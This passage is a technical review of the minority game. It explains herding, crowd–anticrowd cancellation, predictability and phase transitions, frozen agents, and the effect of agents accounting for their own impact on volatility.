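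Manuca and colleagues checked how often the winning side changed between the first and second occurrence of a history, between the third and fourth, and so on. With 101 agents and a short memory, it changed almost every time. At m = 5 it still changed about 70% of the time. Individual agents' scores also fit this explanation. In the herding regime, the most successful agents were those whose two strategies were most alike. They have fewer chances to switch, so they join the crowd less often. At larger alphas, having similar strategies no longer helped, and the agents who behaved most differently from the rest did best.

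In *The Full Strategy Minority Game*, Acosta, Caridi and colleagues (2011) prove that a game alternates in this way with probability 1 in the special case where it has exactly one copy of every possible agent. They then estimate the volatility of an ordinary game in the herding regime by treating it as a random sample of these agents.

A longer memory weakens the herd because more happens before the same history returns. Suppose that one of an agent's two strategies has just gained a point on the other. In each later round, the gap between them grows by one point with probability 1/4, shrinks by one with probability 1/4, and stays the same with probability 1/2, if only correct choices earn points. The gap therefore follows a random walk. Over the roughly 2^m rounds until the history returns, it typically moves by an amount of the order of √(2^m), and the chance that it ends where it started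 is of the order of 1/√(2^m). So about N/√(2^m) agents still have the original gap and switch together. Random variation in the agents' choices is of the order of √N, and herding should dominate while

N/√(2^m) > √N.

This is the same as 2^m < N, or alpha below 1. (The paper by Manuca and colleagues prints some of the exponents in this argument with the wrong sign, but the conclusion requires this form.)

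For 101 agents, √N is about 10. The estimated number who switch together is about 50 at m = 2, 13 at m = 6 and 3 at m = 10. Manuca and colleagues present this only as a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it puts the end of herding at too high a value of m, since the simulated group does best at m = 6. But it explains why the ratio of histories to agents matters, and why the change comes at a ratio not too far from 1.

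The group can do better than random play even while agents are still overreacting. Suppose 60 of 100 agents are on the losing side. If 10 of them switch, the split is perfect. If 15 switch, the other side becomes the majority, but a split of 55 to 45 is still better than 60 to 40. The imbalance gets worse only when more than 20 switch. D'Hulst and Rodgers study a simple model in which a fixed fraction of the larger group moves to the smaller one. Over many random starting splits, adaptation starts to do harm at exactly twice the fraction that gives the lowest variance.

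A similar relationship has been reported in the minority game, where the crossing point of 0.21 is about half the reported value for the minimum, 0.45. In that game, a larger alpha corresponds to a weaker reaction. The number of agents who switch also depends on how quickly they respond to losses, which can vary separately from alpha.

### Crowds and anticrowds

Herding explains the high volatility at small values of alpha, but not how volatility falls well below 1 or why it then returns to 1. In *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*, Johnson, Hart and Hui explain the whole curve by how far crowds and anticrowds cancel out. Agents using the same strategy form a crowd and choose the same side as each other whatever the history. Agents using the exact opposite strategy form an anticrowd and always choose the other side. If 15 agents use a strategy and 12 use its opposite, 12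 from each group cancel out, and the remaining three act as a block.

The calculation becomes manageable with a smaller set of strategies. Hart and Johnson's *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* uses a set of 2 × 2^m strategies, chosen so that any two either are exact opposites or agree after exactly half the histories. For m = 2, one such set consists of −−−−, ++−−, +−+−, −++− and their opposites. Simulations with eight such strategies give nearly the same volatility as those with all 16.

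If all histories occur about equally often, pairs of strategies that agree half the time contribute nothing to the average of A². Only the crowds and anticrowds remain, so

volatility = average of Σ(n − n′)² / N,

where n is the number of agents using a strategy and n′ the number using its opposite. The sum runs over all 2^m pairs of opposites. (Johnson and colleagues use the head count, which adds a factor of 1/4.) The smaller set also helps to explain the role of alpha. Although the number of possible tables grows enormously with m, the number that differ substantially is only 2 × 2^m, and alpha is half the number of these strategies per agent.

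The next table applies the formula to 64 agents, a number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The first row uses the theory's expected crowd sizes for agents with two strategies each. The other two rows are invented examples of what the theory describes at larger alphas.

| Memory | Alpha | Pairs of opposites | Numbers of agents using them | Sum of squares | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
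| m = 2 | 0.06 | 4 | 15 against 1, 13 against 3, 11 against 5, 9 against 7 | 336 | 5.25 |
| m = 5 | 0.5 | 32 | 24 pairs with 1 against 1, 8 pairs with 2 against 0 | 32 | 0.5 |
| m = 10 | 16 | 1,024 | 64 pairs with 1 against 0, the rest unused | 64 | 1 |

The numbers in the first row follow from ranking the eight strategies by score. An agent uses the top strategy whenever it holds it, which has a probability of 1 − (7/8)², or 15/64. It uses the bottom strategy only if both of its draws produced that strategy, which has a probability of 1/64. When a strategy gains a point, its opposite loses one, so the best strategy is always the opposite of the worst. The largest crowd therefore has almost no anticrowd. In general, the expected number of agents using the strategy in position r, out of a total of a = 2 × 2^m, is

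N × ([1 − (r − 1)/a]^s − [1 − r/a]^s).

For 101 agents with m = 2 and two strategies each, the resulting volatility is 8.3, below the upper limit of 13 from the herding argument.

In the second row, most agents have an opponent whose choice cancels theirs. This can happen at intermediate values of alpha because some agents hold only strategies that have been doing badly and must use one of them. In the third row, there are so many strategies that agents rarely share one or meet its opposite, so they act almost independently.

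Hart and Johnson tested the formula by recording how many simulated agents used each strategy over 1,000 rounds, in 16 games. The volatility they calculated from these numbers closely matched the volatility they measured directly. They also checked how many agents used the opposite of the most popular strategy, in a population of 101 agents with two strategies each. At m = 2, the opposite strategy was the least popular. At m = 5 it tended to be very popular too, and at m = 10 it could be almost anywhere in the ranking.

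The close match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because volatility follows almost by arithmetic once someone has counted the agents using each strategy. The theory still has to predict those counts. For large alphas, Hart and Johnson's approximation gives a volatility of 1 − 1/(2 × alpha), which is 0.61 for 101 agents at m = 7 and 0.95 at m = 10. The shape is right, but the derivation allows for agents using opposite strategies while assuming that no two agents use the same one. If agents ended up on strategies independently of one another, two agents would be as likely to use the same strategy as opposite ones, and volatility would be 1.

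Adaptation must therefore lead agents to use opposite strategies more often than they share the same one, and the crowd theory does not fully explain how. Hart and Johnson acknowledge that they have no exact expression for the popularity rank of a strategy's opposite.

Manuca and colleagues' analysis suggests part of the answer. After any one history, about half of the agents have two strategies that give the same choice, so they cannot respond to what happened the last time that history occurred. If, by chance, more of them choose + than −, then − tends to win, and the other agents come to prefer strategies that give −, which partly offsets the imbalance.

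Agents choose whole strategies, and a strategy that helps after one history may do harm after another. Savit and colleagues argue that this conflict gets harder to resolve as the number of histories grows. With 101 agents and a memory of 11 rounds, the pattern of winners is almost the same as if every agent tossed a coin to choose between its two strategies.

Crowds also matter in the El Farol bar problem. Johnson and colleagues simulated agents who drew their predictors from a pool of 60, and compared the fluctuations in attendance with two models. In the first, each agent decides independently, with a probability that fills the bar on average. In the second, all agents with the same active predictor act as a block. When there were more agents than places, the first model approximated the fluctuations poorly and the second came much closer. The second model did not include anticrowds, which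 are harder to define for the bar because its predictors do not come in pairs of clear opposites.

### Why more strategies make coordination worse

In simulations, agents with more strategies generally coordinate less well. When Manuca and colleagues increased the number of strategies per agent from two to six, the volatility curve kept its general shape, but the dip below 1 became shallower and moved to a larger alpha. With a very large number of strategies, the dip disappears, and volatility falls towards 1 as alpha grows and stays there. De Almeida and Menche, in *Quantifying a certain "advantage law"*, likewise found that groups with four strategies per agent did worse than groups with two, except at long memories, where both were close to random play.

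Crowd theory attributes this to smaller anticrowds. An anticrowd consists of agents whose best strategy scores poorly, and an agent with many strategies usually has a better one. In the example of 64 agents with m = 2, increasing the strategies per agent from two to six raises the expected number of agents using the top strategy from 15 to 35 and lowers the expected number using its opposite from 1 to nearly zero. Volatility rises from 5.25 to about 25.

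If every agent held every strategy, then after a near-even round each agent would have a top-scoring strategy that picks the side that won last time, so everyone would choose that side and lose. Manuca and colleagues show that near-even rounds would then alternate with rounds that nobody wins. Volatility would be (N + 1)/2 regardless of the agents' memory length, or 51 for 101 agents.

Johnson and colleagues also report that curves for different numbers of strategies per agent (s) nearly coincide when plotted against 2 × 2^m/(N × s), the number of substantially different strategies divided by the total number the agents hold. By this measure, doubling the number of strategies per agent has much the same effect as doubling the number of agents. The curves coincide most closely when s is at least 4.

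*Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* reports that all agents earn less when each receives more strategies, at least when alpha is above its critical value. An extra strategy gives an agent another option, but when everyone has one, more agents can end up making the same choice.

### How far the curve survives other rules

In *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs*, Li, VanDeemen and Savit replaced the standard payoff of one point per winner in groups of 51, 101 and 201 agents. Some of the new payoffs strongly favoured small minorities, some favoured large ones, and one divided a fixed prize among the winners. In another test, with 101 agents, each winner got ten points instead of one if the minority had exactly a chosen size, such as 43. The volatility curve hardly changed in any of these games, and its minimum stayed at an alpha of about 0.35.

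This is surprising when payoffs favour small minorities, because agents could earn more by taking turns in a small winning group, each losing most of the time in return for an occasional large win. Li and colleagues argue that agents do not find such a schedule because they choose strategies by cumulative score, which reflects average performance and not a plan for when to lose.

In these games, however, volatility no longer measures the common good well. If the winners share a fixed prize, the group's total payoff is the same however the agents split. If each winner's payoff is inversely proportional to the square of the minority's size, the total is larger when the minority is smaller. In simulations with this second payoff, agents' average earnings appeared to be lowest near the alpha where volatility was lowest.

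The payoff does affect volatility at very small values of alpha, where the standard game is less volatile than most other versions. Its one-point rewards allow an agent's strategies to tie after every second occurrence of a history, and these ties produce the near-even rounds in the herding cycle. When the reward depends on the size of the minority, exact ties almost never happen, so the group usually swings from one side to the other without a near-even round in between.

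A common response to a shared signal is enough to produce herding, even if the signal is random rather than a record of past winners. Yeung and Zhang describe work by Cavagna in which volatility hardly changed when a random string replaced the public history, provided that all agents saw the same string. *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* reports that the two-step cycle survives this replacement, although a longer cycle of 2 × 2^m rounds disappears. *Multichoice Minority Game* reports a similar but weaker cycle in games with more than two options.

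Coordination at intermediate alphas is less robust. De Almeida and Menche added agents who always join the winning side, as if they knew the result in advance. In one version, these extra agents lose if they overfill the winning side. Adding ten of them to 101 ordinary agents with two strategies each raised average volatility above the random level at every memory length, eliminating the dip. In a second version, the extra agents always share the reward. They may have helped slightly at short memories, presumably because herding leaves so much room on the winning side, but at long memories even five of them made the outcome worse than random. No learning rule could give agents this foresight, so the experiment mainly tests how much disturbance the coordination can withstand, and extra agents making up less than a tenth of the population were enough to destroy it.

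A small alpha doesn't always lead to severe herding. According to *Physics and Complexity* (2012), the outcome below the critical alpha depends on the strategies' starting scores, and *Dynamics of a spherical minority game* describes volatility there as very sensitive to initial conditions. Standard simulations start every strategy at zero, so a single point can change an agent's preference. An agent that starts with a large gap between its strategies' scores would not switch after one win or loss, which should make it harder for a crowd to form.

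All these variants keep the fixed strategy tables, which *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes as a major limitation of the original model. The review covers newer simulations in which agents learn in other ways. Agents that use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, can reach optimal coordination. In another model, individual agents behave almost randomly, but a weak tendency to choose opposite sides keeps volatility low. In a study that mixed Q-learners with ordinary minority-game agents, the group used the resource best at an intermediate proportion of the two.

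## Predictability and the two phases of the minority game

Volatility measures how well a group does, but not what its agents have learned. In the minority game, agents can only learn which side tends to win after each public history. Predictability, H, measures how much of this pattern they have left unexploited. H is zero at small alpha, where groups do worst, and becomes positive at an alpha of about 0.34, close to where they do best.

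### Two parts of the waste

To calculate H, take all the rounds that follow a given history, average their net votes and square the result. H is the mean of these squares over all 2^m histories:

H = (1/2^m) × Σ ⟨A|h⟩²,

where ⟨A|h⟩ is the average net vote after history h. Because of the squaring, a tendency towards +1 after one history cannot cancel a tendency towards −1 after another.

The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance. Applying this to each history gives

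average of A² = H + remaining fluctuation,

where the remaining fluctuation is the variance of the net vote around its average for each history. (If some histories occur more often than others, they count for more in both terms.) Dividing by N turns the left side into volatility. The table shows the split for an invented group of 101 agents in which only two histories occur.

| History | Net vote on four occasions | Average | Squared average | Average of A² | Remaining fluctuation |
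|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++ | +5, +9, +7, +11 | +8 | 64 | 69 | 5 |
| +− | +9, −9, +7, −7 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Mean of the two | | | 32 (= H) | 67 | 35 |

The group wastes about the same amount after both histories. But side −1 always wins after ++, so any strategy with a − in that row wins every time that history occurs. After +−, each side wins half the time, so a fixed table can do no better than guessing at random.

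### What the record still reveals

Manuca and colleagues looked for this kind of advantage in simulations of 101 agents with two strategies each by counting how often each side won after each history. With m = 4, each side won half the time after all 16 histories, so knowing the last four winners did not help predict the next one. With m = 6, the shares were clearly uneven. The mutual information between the last m winners and the next winner was zero at memory lengths below the one with the lowest volatility and positive above it. With m below 5, no agent won more than half the time, while at longer memories some agents did significantly better than guessing.

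At m = 4, the shares were more even than fair coin tosses would produce. In 100 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about five. In the game, the two sides' win counts after any given history never differed by more than one, because the herding cycle makes wins alternate. The sequence of winners was still not random, since the shares became uneven when Manuca and colleagues grouped the rounds by the last five winners instead of four. Agents with a memory of four rounds could not use this pattern.

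The group does worst where its agents have used up all the information they can see. This is possible because H is only one part of the waste. H is zero whenever the net votes after each history average to zero, and herding achieves this with large votes in alternating directions, as in the +− row of the table.

When alpha is very large, plenty of information remains because the agents hardly coordinate. After any one history, the half of the agents whose two strategies agree cast fixed votes, which rarely cancel out. For 101 agents, the typical imbalance is about 7. If the other agents choose between their two strategies at random, they don't correct this imbalance, and H/N is about 1/2. Their random choices add another 1/2 per agent to the fluctuations, for a volatility of 1. Random play has the same volatility, but its H is zero because no agent's choice depends on the history. Manuca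 and colleagues found that at long memories the same side wins on two different occurrences of a history about two-thirds of the time, compared with half under random play.

In *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, Challet and Marsili named the two phases according to whether both sides win equally often after every history. They do in the symmetric phase, where H is zero. In the asymmetric phase, where H is positive, one side wins more often after at least some histories.

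The symmetric phase is still predictable in one sense. An observer could do well by betting against the side that won the last time the same history occurred, and in the asymmetric phase by betting on that side again. The agents cannot bet against the last winner in this way, because a fixed table gives the same answer each time a history occurs. Challet and Marsili, who treat the game as a toy market, conclude that the transition between the phases is the only point where neither kind of opportunity exists.

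### Why learning reduces H and not volatility

Challet, Marsili and Zecchina explain why agents remove predictability without removing waste in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*. Their model has linear payoffs, two strategies per agent, and a random signal that everyone sees in place of the public history. Each agent is more likely, but not certain, to use its higher-scoring strategy.

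Each agent i has a leaning, x_i, which is +1 if it always uses its first strategy, −1 if it always uses its second, and 0 if it uses both equally often. The average net vote after history h is then

⟨A|h⟩ = F_h + Σ d_ih × x_i.

Here F_h is the combined vote of the agents whose two strategies agree after that history. For those agents, d_ih is zero. For the others, it is the choice in the agent's first strategy, +1 or −1. Substituting this expression into the definition of H makes H a function of the leanings alone.

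Over many rounds, an agent's first strategy gains on its second if the first tends to choose against the average net vote in the rows where the two differ. The score gap changes in proportion to the average of −d_ih × ⟨A|h⟩ over all histories. Shifting the agent's leaning in this direction also reduces H. Agents that follow their own scores therefore move down the slope of H, although none of them computes it.

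The agents do not perform gradient descent on volatility. If they switch strategies independently of one another, each adds about ½ × (1 − x_i²) to the remaining fluctuation. This contribution is largest for agents that divide their time equally between two strategies and zero for those that always use the same one. The scores do not reflect this part of the waste because agents ignore their own impact on the outcome.

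A group can bring H to zero if some set of leanings makes the average net vote zero after every history. Suppose that after one history 30 agents always choose +1, 20 always choose −1, and the other 51 can choose either. The average net vote is zero if those 51 choose −1 about 60% of the time. But each agent has only one leaning for all histories, so correcting the balance after one history disturbs it after others. The group must meet one condition per history and has one adjustable leaning per agent, so the ratio of histories to agents affects whether H can reach zero.

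The transition comes at a lower alpha than the value of 1 that this counting alone would give, because leanings cannot go beyond −1 or +1 and an agent at either limit can no longer adjust. *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game* therefore counts only the agents that can still adjust. At the transition, their number equals the number of histories, so the critical alpha is 1 minus the share of agents at a limit. For two strategies per agent, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina calculate a critical alpha of 0.3374, so about 66% of agents are at a limit. With 101 agents, the transition would come at about 34 histories, between m = 5 and m = 6, which fits the change that Manuca and colleagues saw. According to *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, the critical alpha for agents with s strategies is about s/2 − 0.66, which gives 1.34 for four strategies.

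Challet and Marsili tested a special case in which each agent's two strategies are exact opposites. No votes are fixed, so agents have no imbalance to learn about and correct. In simulations, volatility did not fall below the level of random play at any alpha. Coordination in the standard game thus appears to depend on some agents compensating for choices that others cannot change.

### Frozen agents

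Agents at a limit are frozen: they always use the same strategy because its lead keeps growing. The strategy has to stay ahead even while the agent is using it, which is hard because the agent's own vote adds to the side the strategy picks and makes the strategy look worse. Agents that do not freeze keep switching between two strategies because each seems better when the other is in use. Frozen agents earn more on average.

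If all scores start at zero, no agent freezes in the symmetric phase, because neither side has a lasting advantage that would let one strategy pull ahead. Just above the transition, about two-thirds of agents are frozen. The share then falls as alpha grows, because an agent's two strategies tend to perform about equally well over very many histories.

The next table gives values for a very large group with two strategies per agent, calculated from the equations of this theory.

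| Alpha | H/N | Remaining fluctuation/N | Volatility | Frozen agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.337 (transition) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 66% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 8% |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0% |

Both parts of the waste grow with alpha. Near the transition, the agents have corrected nearly all the imbalance from fixed votes, and most have stopped switching, which keeps the remaining fluctuation low.

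### What the exact solution covers

Minimising H for one particular group is straightforward, but the answer depends on which strategies the agents happened to draw. The replica method gives the typical answer for very large groups. Physicists developed it for spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms interact in random ways. It takes several copies, or replicas, of a group with the same strategies, averages over all possible draws, and then lets the number of copies shrink to zero. This avoids averaging a logarithm over every draw, which is much harder. The simplest version treats every pair of copies as equally similar, which works here because H is a sum of squares and so is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys.

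*Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game* supports the replica method's result without the strange step of letting a number of copies shrink to zero. It follows the learning process through time, for agents who update their scores only after averaging over all the signals, and arrives at the same formula for the share of frozen agents.

The critical alpha, and the values of H and the frozen share above it, are known exactly for infinitely large groups that respond to equally frequent random signals. Volatility is less settled. *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game* derives volatility above the transition and finds that it does not depend on how fast agents learn, but Sherrington, in *The Minority Game: a statistical physics perspective*, considers it incompletely solved even there. According to Moro, the type of phase transition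 is also unclear, because H rises gradually from zero while the frozen share seems to jump.

Below the transition, the theory correctly gives H as zero but leaves out the herding cycle, so it cannot by itself predict volatility there. Yeung and Zhang note that minimising H remains a valid description in this phase if agents learn extremely slowly. In that case volatility could not exceed 1/2, because H is zero and each agent contributes at most 1/2 to the remaining fluctuation. The large losses in the symmetric phase therefore come from the way agents respond to each result, not from the lack of usable information.

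### Does the record of past winners matter?

The theory uses random signals, but agents in the original game respond to the record of past winners. Replacing that record with a randomly generated history shown to every agent hardly changes volatility. Cavagna, in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, found that the minimum in volatility also stays in the same place and still becomes shallower when agents have more strategies. When each agent received its own random history, the group did only as well as random play at every memory length. Cavagna concluded that agents need to share information, whether true or false, and that the model does not allow forecasting based on an understanding of the past.

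In *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, Challet and Marsili replied that this equivalence holds only in the symmetric phase. In their simulations with a memory of eight rounds, real histories in the asymmetric phase led to lower volatility, lower H and more frozen agents than random histories did. *Influence of external information in the minority game* reports the same difference between the phases.

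The explanation is how often each history occurs. With m = 2, for example, the history ++ can only lead to ++ again or to +−. If + usually wins after ++, that history tends to repeat and others become rarer. The agents then face fewer histories in practice, which has the same effect as a smaller alpha. Above the transition, a smaller alpha improves coordination. In the symmetric phase, both sides are equally likely to win after any history, so all histories occur about equally often.

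Challet and Marsili point out that the order of the histories need not matter for this effect. Random histories drawn with the right frequencies would produce the same results, but researchers learn those frequencies only by letting the agents play.

In *Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories*, Coolen developed a theory of the game with real histories. Its basic equations are exact, though he needed approximations to solve them. The transition comes at the same alpha as with random histories. The differences in how often each history occurs are large well above the transition and disappear as alpha falls towards it. In a simulation with 8,193 agents and an alpha of 2, the standard deviation of the histories' frequencies was about 60% of their mean.

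Memory also has some effect in the symmetric phase. *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* describes simulations with up to 3,232 agents. When alpha was below about 0.2, volatility was higher with real histories than with random ones, and the gap widened as the number of agents increased. Earlier studies had used 101 agents, and at that size the variation between runs probably hid the difference.

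With real histories, each history tends to occur once every 2^m rounds. After two such passes, wins and losses cancel and all strategies return to nearly equal scores. Random histories do not produce this regular reset, so scores drift further apart, agents stick with a strategy for longer, and fewer switch at once. Ho, Man and colleagues argue in *Comment on 'Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories'* that Coolen's approximations fail in this phase because they rely on correlations in the record fading quickly, which the herding cycle prevents.

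The sequence of winners can also reveal differences that don't show up in volatility. In *Quantifying Complexity in the Minority Game*, Rajković and Mihailović measured the complexity of this sequence by how far a computer could rebuild it by copying earlier parts. The complexity peaked at an alpha of about 0.34 when the histories were real but was about the same at every memory length when they were invented, although the volatility curves for the two cases looked much alike.

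In these experiments, agents who all see the same random signals coordinate almost as well as agents who see the true record of past winners. They can learn how the rest of the population responds to each signal, even though random signals carry no information about the order of past winners. If more agents always choose + than always choose − after a certain signal, then − has an advantage whenever that signal appears, and strategies that choose − after it gain points over time.

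Cavagna's conclusion about forecasting is therefore right only in a narrow sense. In the asymmetric phase, the shared signal helps predict the winning side, and agents learn from this even if the signal is unrelated to past outcomes. In the symmetric phase, the signal no longer helps predict the winning side. If strategies start with equal scores there, agents mostly react together to what happened the last time they saw the same signal.

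### Different starting scores can prevent herding

Above the transition, the strategies' starting scores do not affect long-run volatility, because H has a single minimum and learning leads to it from any starting point. Below the transition, many different sets of leanings bring H to zero, and the starting scores help determine which one the group reaches. Sherrington shows simulations with three different starting gaps between the scores of each agent's two strategies, and their volatilities agree above the transition but differ below it. Large gaps leave most agents frozen even in the symmetric phase, which weakens the swings from side to side.

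Wong, Lim and Gao studied an extreme case of this effect in *Multi-agent Cooperation in Diverse Population Games*. Their agents remembered only one round, and groups ranged from 127 to 32,767 agents, so alpha was below 0.02 and herding should have been severe. Each agent had two strategies whose starting scores differed by the sum of R random steps of +1 or −1, typically about √R points. They call R/N the diversity, and over a wide range volatility fell in proportion to 1/diversity.

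A starting gap between the scores of an agent's two strategies has a lasting effect because every copy of a strategy gains and loses the same points in every round. If two agents have the same pair of strategies but different starting gaps, their gaps always differ by the same amount, so they switch at different times. After each result, only agents whose two strategies have nearly equal scores can switch, and there are about N/√R of them. The net vote then swings back and forth across zero by an amount of that order. Squaring N/√R and dividing by N gives N/R, which is 1/diversity.

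The improvement can be very large. For 32,767 agents with a diversity of 10, where the typical starting gap is about 570 points, the theory gives a volatility of about 0.02, far below random play and below the 0.11 that large groups with equal starting scores reach at the transition. In the limit of extreme diversity, the average of A² in the simulations was about 1.7, compared with a minimum of 1 for an odd number of agents. Wong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to cases where two agents switch together when one would have been enough.

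These gains do not require a controller, because each agent can draw its starting gap at random without knowing anyone else's. But the agents have to wait until the net vote has moved close to zero, which took 1,086 rounds in one run with 127 extremely diverse agents.

Equal starting scores are also the less natural assumption. *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems* points out that they give agents who see only public information and hold the same strategies the same preferences for the rest of the game. Real populations are unlikely to be so uniform.

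## Agents that ignore their own effect on the outcome

In the standard minority game, agents judge all their strategies by the actual net vote. For a strategy they did not use, this is slightly wrong, because using it would have changed the net vote. The error makes strategies look better while they are idle, so agents switch too often. Volatility falls if agents correct the error. In large groups that would otherwise herd, even a tiny correction can be enough to reduce volatility.

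### A strategy that wins only on paper

In the first round of the five-agent game described earlier, − won with two agents against three. Agent 1 then switched from strategy 1a, which had chosen +, to 1b, which had recommended −. But if agent 1 had used 1b in that round, three agents would have chosen −, so + would have won and agent 1 would still have lost. Agent 2 made the same mistake, and both lost when the same history returned in round 3.

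With one point per win, the error arises only when the split is as even as possible. In a four-to-one split, a loser who had switched sides would have won. If 101 agents choose by coin toss, they split 51 to 50 in about 16% of rounds. The error always favours the idle strategy, so it builds up.

With linear payoffs, the standard rule overrates an idle strategy by two points whenever it disagrees with the one in use. Suppose an agent chose a, its idle strategy recommended the opposite, and the net vote was A. The standard rule credits the idle strategy with a × A. But if the agent had used that strategy, the net vote would have been A − 2a, and the payoff a × A − 2.

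Two points matter even though they are small compared with the typical net vote, which is about 10 with 101 agents and larger in bigger groups. De Martino and Marsili explain why in *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game*. The other agents' votes are unrelated to an agent's own choice, so they sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. Its own vote always adds to the side it has chosen, so this small effect never averages out.

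The error can disrupt even the best possible split. If 51 of 101 agents always chose + and 50 always chose −, the group would be in a Nash equilibrium with the lowest possible volatility. Yeung and Zhang point out that standard agents would not stay there. In every round, the 51 losers would credit any unused strategy that recommended −, and some would eventually switch.

### Correcting the score

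In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, Marsili, Challet and Zecchina compare these "naive" agents with "sophisticated" ones, which credit each strategy with what it would really have earned. If the agent chose a and the strategy gives the choice b, the corrected score is

U(next round) = U(this round) − b × (A − a + b).

The brackets contain what the net vote would have been if the agent had followed that strategy. In the five-agent example, 1a and 1b now both lose a point, so agent 1 has no reason to switch.

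A simpler rule keeps the standard score and adds a bonus, η, to whichever strategy the agent is using:

U(next round) = U(this round) − b × A + η (for the strategy in use only).

With η = 0 this is the standard game, and with η = 1 it has almost the same effect as the exact correction, which takes two points from an idle strategy each time the idle strategy and the one in use disagree. Two random strategies disagree about half the time, so the exact correction averages one point per round. De Martino and Marsili also put η into the exact formula, replacing A − a + b with A − η × (a − b), and show that both versions lead to the same results.

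*Incorporating Inertia Into Multi-Agent Systems* argues that full correction takes a lot of computation and is unrealistic for markets, where people usually know only their own wealth and are unlikely to try every strategy. The bonus largely answers the first objection, since an agent only has to favour its current strategy by a fixed amount. The second objection also applies to the standard game, in which agents keep scores for strategies they do not use. Marsili and colleagues accept that the standard rule may be closer to how real people behave in complex situations. But they think it is probably unrealistic that agents in groups that herd never notice their strategies getting worse as soon as they adopt them.

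The bonus also raises the individual agent's payoff. Suppose that one of an agent's strategies would earn 0.5 points per round against the other agents' votes, and the other strategy 0.1. The agent's own vote lowers either payoff by one point. A standard agent subtracts this point only from the score of the strategy it is using, so its better strategy looks worse the more it uses it. The two strategies look equally good when the agent uses the better one 70% of the time, which gives it an average payoff of −0.62. With a bonus of η = 0.5, the share rises to 90% and the payoff to −0.54. From η = 0.6 upwards, the agent can use its better strategy all the time and earn −0.5. But if the bonus is above 1.4 in this example, an agent that starts with the worse strategy never switches.

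### Minimising waste instead of predictability

Standard agents minimise H, the predictable part of the waste, but sophisticated agents minimise volatility itself. With linear payoffs, an agent that raises its own payoff by changing sides lowers A² by exactly twice its gain. For example, if four of five agents are on the + side and one of them switches, its payoff rises by 4, from −3 to +1, and A² falls by 8, from 9 to 1. As long as agents calculate their own gains correctly and adjust gradually, their selfish changes reduce the group's waste until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve its payoff by changing alone.

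In these equilibria each agent always uses the same strategy. If the other agents' behaviour is fixed, volatility changes linearly as one agent shifts from one strategy to the other, so it is lowest when the agent uses only one of them. The agents' choices then contain no randomness, and all the remaining waste is predictable. A newcomer with the right table could profit from it, but none of the existing agents can do better with the tables they hold.

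Marsili and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on volatility in these equilibria. For agents with two strategies it is

(1 − 0.56/√alpha)²

when alpha is above about 0.32, and zero below that. At an alpha of 1 the bound is 0.19, compared with 0.35 for standard agents. At an alpha of 4 it is 0.52, compared with 0.74. In simulations with 128 signals, the volatility of actual equilibria was close to the bound, especially when agents had few strategies.

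Extra strategies now help the group, whereas they hurt it in the standard game. With four strategies per agent instead of two, the bound at an alpha of 4 falls from 0.52 to 0.24. Adding agents while keeping the number of histories fixed also keeps lowering volatility, but in the standard game the agents begin to herd.

The number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of agents. De Martino and Marsili calculated the growth rate, and their result agreed well with a complete count for groups of up to 20 agents. Each agent follows its own scores, and the starting scores help determine which equilibrium the group reaches, so the agents do not have to agree on one beforehand.

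Using the real record of winners helps these agents even more. Every agent always reacts to a given history in the same way, so the record soon falls into a loop. Marsili and colleagues found that the number of histories in the loop grows only with the square root of the number of possible histories. The agents therefore face far fewer situations, as if alpha were much smaller, and a smaller alpha always means less waste for agents that count their own impact.

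### How a tiny correction can have a large effect

The effect of η is easiest to see without any public history. Marsili and Challet, in *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets*, study agents who simply learn whether + or − has been doing better. Each keeps a running tally, which changes after every round by

−(A − η × a)/N,

and a higher tally makes the agent more likely to choose +. With η = 0, every agent's tally changes by the same amount. If the agents start with no preference and adjust gradually, they go on tossing coins, and volatility stays at 1.

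With η above zero, an agent that has just chosen + gets a small push towards choosing + again. Small differences between agents therefore grow until each agent has committed to one side. If too many lean towards +, the −A term pushes them all back, so the group ends up evenly divided. For an even number of agents, A is then zero in every round. A smaller η slows this process but leads to the same result.

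The full game behaves similarly when alpha is below 0.3374, the transition point for standard agents. In that range, many combinations of leanings bring H to zero, and standard agents have no reason to prefer those with little switching. The bonus favours combinations in which agents stay with one strategy, so in very large groups volatility drops suddenly as soon as η is above zero. The drop can be several orders of magnitude if the group was herding. When alpha is above the transition point, volatility falls gradually as η rises.

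Marsili and colleagues checked this with simulations at alphas of about 0.08 and 0.63. The results matched the theory for moderate values of η but not above 0.5. They attribute the discrepancy to the limited size of the simulated groups.

De Martino and Marsili worked out the resulting phase diagram for agents with two strategies. It has up to four regions when 0 < η ≤ 1.

| Alpha | Agents' behaviour | Waste per agent in very large groups | Stable outcomes |
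|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.090 | Each uses one strategy | Zero | Many |
| From 0.090 to a first boundary | Each uses one strategy | Above zero, the same for every η | Many |
| Between the first and second boundaries | Some use both strategies | Depends on η | Many |
| Above the second boundary | Some use both strategies | Depends on η | One |

Both boundaries depend on η. When η is 1, only the first two regions remain, so there are many equilibria at every alpha. The calculation is an approximation, but it closely matches De Martino and Marsili's simulations. They expect an exact solution to need infinitely many further steps.

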